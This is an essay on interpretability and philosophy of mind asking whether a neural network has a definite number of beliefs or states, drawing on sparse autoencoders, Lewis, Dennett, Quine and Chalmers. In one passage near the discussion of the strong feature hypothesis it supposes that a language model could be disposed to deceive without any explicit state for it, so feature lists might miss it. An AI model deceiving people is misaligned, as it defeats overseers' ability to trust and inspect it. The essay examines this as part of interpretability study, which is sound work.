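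Lewis allows that the belief about Collingwood could be defined as one state, that of having any mental map on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. But he denies that such a state can cause anything, because too many different maps would qualify. His example is meat that someone fried in Footscray. It cooked because someone fried it, not because it was "either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora". In the same way, a person's actual map guides their behaviour, and the set of all maps that agree with it on one point does not. This is also a reason to doubt that the region of weight space for "dogs have fur" is a belief that acts as a cause, since a region contains many networks and only one of them is running.

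Lewis remains a realist about the mind. He thinks a person's whole system of beliefs and desires is a real inner state that causes behaviour. On his view, Network A could represent that dogs have fur, even if the question of how many beliefs it has is badly posed.

### Stored and tacit beliefs

Even if the mind does store separate sentences, the number of sentences isn't the number of beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats. Most people agree with this at once, although few have ever had the thought before. If they believed it all along, they believed it *tacitly*, without an explicit record of it.

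Hartry Field proposed that we believe what we have stored explicitly, together with its obvious consequences. This keeps the store small but requires a rule for what is obvious. Suppose a machine stores nine sentences ranking ten people by height: the first is taller than the second, the second than the third, and so on. The machine can combine these to compare any two people.

| What counts as a belief | Number of beliefs about who is taller |
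|---|---:|
| Stored sentences only | 9 |
| Also what follows from two stored sentences | 17 |
| Also what follows from three | 24 |
| Everything that follows | 45 |

The machine and its memory are the same in every row. If it stored 99 sentences about 100 people, the total could be anywhere from 99 to 4,950, depending on how we count. The total would be higher still if we also counted the claim that nobody is taller than themselves, or the combined claim that the first person is taller than the third and snow is white.

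If we say that someone believes whatever they would agree to when asked, we don't have to choose a number of steps, but we also count answers that they work out on the spot. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in their head and says 102 has probably just formed that belief. William Lycan examined several definitions of tacit belief, and any such definition has to deal with this difficulty, among others.

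The distinction between explicit and tacit belief is clear for the machine because we can look up which sentences it stores. It is much less clear for a map, which shows the order of neighbouring towns and of distant ones in the same way. It is also unclear for Network A. The three animals and seven properties in its original training set can be combined into 21 sentences, and Ramsey and colleagues trained it on 16 of them. "Cats have legs" is one of the other five. The network gets its answer to this sentence from the same weights as the answers it was trained to give, so calling it a tacit belief because it wasn't in the training set would describe the network's history more than its current state.

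### Vehicles, contents and beliefs

These disputes involve three different counts: vehicles, the contents they carry, and the system's beliefs. The table gives these counts for Network A under some of the rules discussed. The figure of two clusters assumes that the network learned the rule about mammals and fish.

| What we count | Rule | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Vehicles | All the weights and offsets together | 1 |
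| Vehicles | Clusters that the output unit treats differently | 2 |
| Contents | Sentences in the training set | 16 |
| Beliefs | Sentences known to get the right answer, trained or not | 18 |
| Beliefs | Separate states that can be active or idle | 0 |

Other rules are possible. If the network believes only the sentences for which it gives the output "true", the 18 beliefs become 11.

The number of contents doesn't determine the number of vehicles, because a vehicle need not have the same structure as what it represents. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, says two traditions disagree about this. Those who believe in a language of thought explain the structure of our thoughts by a matching structure in the brain. Connectionists allow that a quite different structure could explain it. If the connectionists are right, a thought about a blue square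 can have two conceptual parts even if no two parts of the brain or network correspond to them.

Counting contents also requires its own rule. Lewis discusses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who has heard that London is a pretty city and lives in an ugly city without realising it is London. Pierre has thoughts about one city if we identify contents by the things they are about, but two if we identify them by how things seem to him. Lewis thinks both descriptions are legitimate, but that we need the second to explain what Pierre does. For example, Pierre might take a bus to visit the pretty city, but would never pay to visit the ugly one.

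An SAE's latents are candidate vehicles, and researchers' descriptions of them are candidate contents. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is one vehicle with at least two contents. In Gemma 2 2B, latents 6510 and 1085 both carry the content "starts with S", at least when the word is "short". A list of distinct descriptions could therefore be shorter or longer than a list of the model's representational states.

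We couldn't count the model's beliefs from either list. A latent for dogs and a latent for fur could both be active when the model reads "dogs have fur" and when it reads "dogs don't have fur". To find a belief, we would also need to know how the model combines the two and whether it treats the result as true.

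## Does non-uniqueness show that there is no fact about the number?

SAEs disagree with one another so often that it is tempting to conclude that a network has no definite number of states. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. Different dictionaries fit the same activations equally well.
2. Nothing else about the network favours one of these dictionaries.
3. Therefore, no fact fixes how many content-bearing states the activations contain.

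The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because neither of the first two steps is about a number. Two dictionaries can differ in every entry and still have the same length. To support the conclusion, dictionaries would have to fit equally well and differ in length, but most of the evidence shows only one or the other. SAEs trained with different seeds fit about equally well, but their dictionaries have the same length because researchers chose it. SAEs of different sizes don't fit equally well, and the error falls by more than half across the eight GPT-2 SAEs.

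### Failed searches and real ties

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between dictionaries trained from different seeds to the many local optima of the loss, which are dictionaries that no small change would improve. These differences don't show that no single dictionary has the lowest loss. One could exist, and training could still stop at a different local optimum for each seed.

Finding that dictionary wouldn't settle the question, because the wrong latents can have a lower loss than the right ones. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, latents that mixed several features gave a lower error than the true features did.

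Dictionaries of different lengths can also tie exactly on reconstruction, as the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries for the coloured shapes do. So the first step of the argument is true in some cases where the lengths differ, and the argument then depends on the second step.

### Underdetermined or indeterminate

A question is *underdetermined* if the evidence we have leaves it open, and *indeterminate* if there is no fact to find. Nobody can discover how many fish were in the Thames on the day of the Battle of Hastings, but there was a number. If "nothing else favours one dictionary" means that no current test does, there could likewise be a fact about how many states the network represents.

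Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make only the weaker claim in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They call SAE features underdetermined as mechanisms because the features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one thing should check whether the same computation survives in the wider population without that neuron, and a researcher who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them are enough.

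Unlike with the Thames, researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a paradox that we completely understand a network's implementation but have no obvious way to turn that knowledge into an understanding of the whole. If there is a number of states, it must therefore follow from facts researchers can already inspect, together with an account of what makes something a state, and not from a measurement that nobody has managed to take.

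We can inspect everything in the network and still not find a number, but that doesn't show that there isn't one. People can know all the relevant facts without knowing what follows from them. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win. Every player knows the rules, but nobody has worked out the answer.

A number could also exist only relative to a *grain*, a rule for how finely to divide things. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that if we hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for the number, they don't know whether to count cards or packs. For one full pack, the answers 52 and 1 are both correct and don't conflict.

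A count can depend on how finely we distinguish things without being indeterminate, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, the number of hills in a range depends on how far the ground must drop between two summits for them to count as two hills. If we set the drop at 30 metres, there is an answer. To show that a network has no definite number of states at all, we would have to fix how finely we distinguish states and find that the count still varies.

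### Many bases, one number

A *basis* of a plane is a set of directions from which we can build every point in exactly one way, by stretching, shrinking or reversing the directions and adding the results. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a basis, and so do (1, 1) and (1, −1). The point (3, 1) is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) in the first basis and 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) in the second. Rotating a basis gives another basis, so a plane has infinitely many.

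Every basis for a plane has two members. With one direction, we can describe only the points on a line. With three, we can always build at least one from the others, so the points no longer have unique descriptions. The plane therefore has a definite number of dimensions, even though no particular pair of directions is the plane's own. It is a bad argument to say that the plane has no definite number of dimensions because many bases are equally good, and the argument from SAEs has the same form.

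The example shows only that the members can vary while the number stays the same. Whether the number stays the same depends on the rules for combining directions. The latents of an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so suppose we can stretch or shrink directions but not reverse them. Combinations of the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) then reach every point in the plane, and so do combinations of the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Removing any direction from either set puts some points out of reach.

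Under this rule, two sets can differ in size even when neither has an unnecessary member. In a space of *n* dimensions, the sizes of such sets range from *n* + 1 to 2*n*, which is 769 to 1,536 for GPT-2 small's activations. Asking for the smallest possible set gives a single number again, but it adds a preference for short lists that doesn't come from the plane itself.

Even a number that doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary can be the wrong count of states. The nine activations for coloured shapes span only five dimensions, because we can build some of them from others. For example, the activation for a red circle is the one for a red square plus the one for a blue circle minus the one for a blue square. The span has five dimensions whichever dictionary we use, but five is neither the number of colours and shapes nor the number of combinations.

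### What seeds and dictionary size can show

If two SAEs trained from different seeds have 16,384 latents each, their totals match however few latents they share. Differences between them are therefore evidence against a unique list of members, but little evidence about the number. The two SAEs resemble two bases of a vector space, except that a theorem guarantees that the bases are the same size, while researchers chose the same size for both SAEs.

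A better candidate for the number of states would be a quantity that stays constant without anyone setting its value. The number of stable latents does not, since in GPT-2 it nearly quadrupled when the dictionary grew fourfold. The subspace that unstable latents share across seeds is more promising, but its size is measured in dimensions, and a space of a given dimension can hold any number of states.

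Growing the dictionary changes the total for two reasons, which support different conclusions. Some new latents carry information that the smaller dictionary lacked, as we would expect if there were a fixed number that it hadn't reached. Others divide or combine what the smaller dictionary already represented, which suggests that the number depends on the grain. To support the view that there is no fact about the number, an experiment would need dictionaries that preserve the same information at the same grain but differ in size. The sets of three and four directions in the plane meet this condition, but the experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma don't isolate such a case.

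### Consistency, usefulness and shared geometry

Song and colleagues are the most hopeful about finding canonical units. They think researchers should establish that training runs agree before asking whether the units are complete or atomic. They think earlier sceptics gave up too soon, because the uniqueness theorems cover sparse dictionaries with more entries than dimensions. If better designs make the runs agree, at least some of the disagreement came from the method rather than the network.

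They also give practical reasons to want different training runs to find the same latents. Researchers could then reuse the labels from one run in the next instead of interpreting thousands of latents again. And if a company publishes latents from an SAE trained on private data, outsiders have more reason to trust the ones that recur across runs.

Even perfect agreement among SAEs of the same size wouldn't determine the number of states. If all SAEs with 16,384 latents agreed with one another, and so did all those with 32,768, we would have two reproducible lists of different lengths. The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues rely on applies only to comparisons between dictionaries of the same size, so we couldn't use it to choose between the lists.

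Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They suggest that researchers either look for such units with other methods or choose a dictionary size for practical reasons. Paulo and Belrose lean further towards the practical view. They regard the latents as a useful way to divide activation space into categories, which we can divide again into narrower ones. On this view, the right number of latents depends on what they are used for. For example, someone who wants to detect when a model is discussing chemistry may need one broad latent, while someone who studies its mistakes about particular elements needs a latent for each element.

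Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend a similar view. They question the assumption of a "One True Decomposition" and point out that feature splitting looks like a failure only under that assumption. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and the mechanisms at one level contain those at the next. None of these levels is the only real one, and which one matters most depends largely on what the researcher wants to explain or change.

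Biology is a good analogy for the claim that the number depends on the level of detail, but a poor one for the claim that there is no number, since a body has a definite number of kidneys and, at any moment, a fairly definite number of cells. The analogy also fits feature splitting better than it fits differences between SAEs trained from different random seeds, because two SAEs of the same size are not a higher and a lower level of description.

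We also need to explain why some dictionaries are more useful than others. If one dictionary lets researchers predict the effects of their interventions much better than another, the difference probably reflects something about the network. Williams and colleagues can accept this, because they judge decompositions partly by how well they support causal understanding. But then a dictionary's usefulness depends partly on the network, and not only on what is convenient for us.

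The closest parallel to the plane comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who suggest that separate runs may find "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same geometry. On this view, the shape the latents cover is a fact about the network, even though the choice of latents is arbitrary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same when the details change. They cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, while the parts of the model that carried it out changed.

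A similar idea appears in the philosophy of language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes a view on which two spaces represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the spaces have different axes or different numbers of dimensions. This is a form of *holism*, on which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words.

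SAEs seem to threaten holism, because they suggest that a model might build the meaning of "king" from separate features such as "masculine" and "royal". Grindrod argues that holism survives if the features are countable. If "countable" means only that we can list the features, the condition is easy to meet, since any dictionary is such a list. If it means that there is one correct total, the disagreement between SAEs makes it doubtful that the condition is met.

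### The strong feature hypothesis

These positions differ about which units to choose, but counting latents also assumes that each thing the network represents has its own direction. Good evidence supports a weak version of this idea, that networks represent *some* features as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* is that we can describe *everything* a network represents in this way, with each direction standing for one simple feature that people can understand. Examples of such directions support the weak version, but even a large number of them wouldn't establish the strong one.

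It is hard to say which features are simple. "Dog" could be a single feature or a summary of many breeds, and we can't determine which from facts about dogs. A network may also have states that correspond to nothing in its input. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might contain something similar. Someone who tried to label this counter from the texts on which it was active might find no pattern, even though it would be a legitimate state to count.

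A more serious difficulty is that a system can represent something without having a separate state for it. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett describes someone saying of a chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was true in the sense that it helped to predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program had the content "get the queen out early". The tendency emerged from many rules and representations working together.

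This is a different kind of tacit representation from the belief that zebras don't wear overcoats, which might follow from other things a person has stored. The program stored no premises from which it could conclude that the queen should come out early. If a language model has goals or rules of this kind, even a perfect list of its feature directions would leave them out.

Someone who believes in a definite number can reply that we should count only explicit states, just as a country can have a definite number of written laws however many unwritten customs it has. The reply is fair, but a list of explicit states could leave out some of what we originally hoped to include, because a model could be disposed to deceive without having an explicit state for it.

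### Logging a system's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses SAEs directly, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) sets a more ambitious goal than listing features. He argues that we need to know a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win a game. He proposes *thought logging*, a method that would record these attitudes over time. One entry might be that the system's goal is to win at chess, and the next that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen.

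A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible because there could be infinitely many, if they include everything that trivially follows from what the system believes. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. As with tacit beliefs, the total then depends on the rule for what to include. But "infinitely many" is a definite answer to how many attitudes a system has, so it doesn't follow that there is no fact about the number.

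Chalmers thinks SAEs are better suited to finding concepts than propositions. He discusses an SAE with 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Just over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own latents, and he suggests a larger SAE might supply many of the missing concepts, which would mean the smaller one was incomplete. Alternatively, the model might represent the remaining boroughs as combinations of other features, in which case a larger SAE could add latents for them without finding any new units.

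He is fairly optimistic that the attitudes themselves are determinate. If we had a complete theory of what gives a state its content, and knew everything about a network's algorithm and relevant surroundings, we should be able to work out what the system believes and wants. He admits nobody has such a theory. Theories based on how a system uses a state often leave its content indeterminate, so many philosophers combine use with *information*, meaning what the state's activity reliably indicates.

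### Quine's rabbits

W. V. Quine had a more radical doubt about whether such a project could have a unique result. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs by. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing at more rabbits won't show which one the word means.

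Quine thinks counting can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", even though one rabbit has many parts. To ask how many gavagais there are, the linguist must already have translated the speaker's words for "how many" and "same". Quine argues that we could always adjust those translations to fit whichever meaning we had chosen for "gavagai". He concludes that there is no fact about which translation is right. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's linguist to engineers who try to work out what a machine's terms designate.

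An SAE latent for "blue square" raises a similar problem. It fires whenever a blue square appears, whether the network has one state for blue squares or two states that always occur together in that case. We can't tell which by watching it fire on more blue squares.

Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found only ordinary underdetermination. Physicists also face rival theories that fit their evidence, but they don't conclude that there are no physical facts. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because two translations could conflict even if we knew every physical fact. This reply is easier to test on neural networks than on human speakers, because researchers can know nearly all the relevant physical facts about a network.

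They also weaken the comparison with Quine's linguist, who observes only what people say and do. As Chalmers explains, Donald Davidson's later version of the problem also starts from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allows the interpreter all the facts about a person as a physical system. In a network, we can check whether a later layer responds to "blue" without "square". These tests also leave some choices open, but they can rule out some interpretations that we couldn't rule out just by observing when a latent fires.

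How a term combines with others is also evidence. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued that such evidence could favour translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" over "rabbit part". If speakers use "gavagai" with their word for "white" only for rabbits that are white all over, and not for a brown rabbit with a white foot, they are probably talking about whole rabbits. The equivalent test for an SAE would be to change only the colour or only the shape of a blue square and see how the network's response changes.

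### Real patterns

Dennett accepts much of Quine's indeterminacy but doesn't conclude that there is nothing to find. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he proposes that a pattern is real if it lets us describe some data in fewer bits than listing it item by item would take. More than one pattern can pass this test. Two observers may see different patterns in the same data, each treating what doesn't fit as noise, and Dennett thinks both can be right.

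Suppose a picture made of 90 columns of ten dots shows black bars on a white background. The dots are perfectly regular except in nine columns between two of the bars, where a random half are black and the rest are white. One observer sees two bars with a noisy gap between them, while another sees one long bar with a noisy middle.

Each observer can describe the picture by giving one colour for every column, which takes 90 bits, and then listing the exceptions. Both descriptions have 45 exceptions, each of which takes about 10 bits to locate, so each description takes about 540 bits, compared with 900 for listing every dot. The two observers disagree about the number of bars even though the grain is the same and their descriptions are equally short and leave equally many exceptions.

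The main objection is that the coding scheme affects which description is shortest, as it does with minimum description length. If we could mark off the nine irregular columns and list their 90 dots directly, the description would take fewer than 200 bits and wouldn't treat those columns as either a bar or a gap. So the tie between the two observers depended on both the picture and a rule for describing pictures.

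Another worry is that too many patterns count as real. The coloured shapes have a short description with six latents and another with nine, but a dictionary of seven, with the six properties and an extra latent for "blue square", is also shorter than a list of every number in every activation. James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Roughly, a pattern isn't real if a more economical one contains the same information. This would exclude the seventh latent, and perhaps the dictionary of nine, but it can't distinguish between two equally economical patterns.

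Philosophers and linguists have begun to apply this idea to language models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that grammatical structure can be a real pattern in a neural network even if no hard-wired circuit corresponds to it. Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask in response whether such patterns are in the head or in the language. The same question arises for SAEs, because people can label an SAE's latents even when the network it was trained on has random weights. In that case, the patterns must come from the text.

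The paper also questions how cleanly interpretability research will show which of a model's possible algorithms are "the real ones". On Dennett's view, several may be real, and each could have a different number of states. But a description counts only if it compresses what the network does, so even if several numbers are correct, it doesn't follow that every number is.
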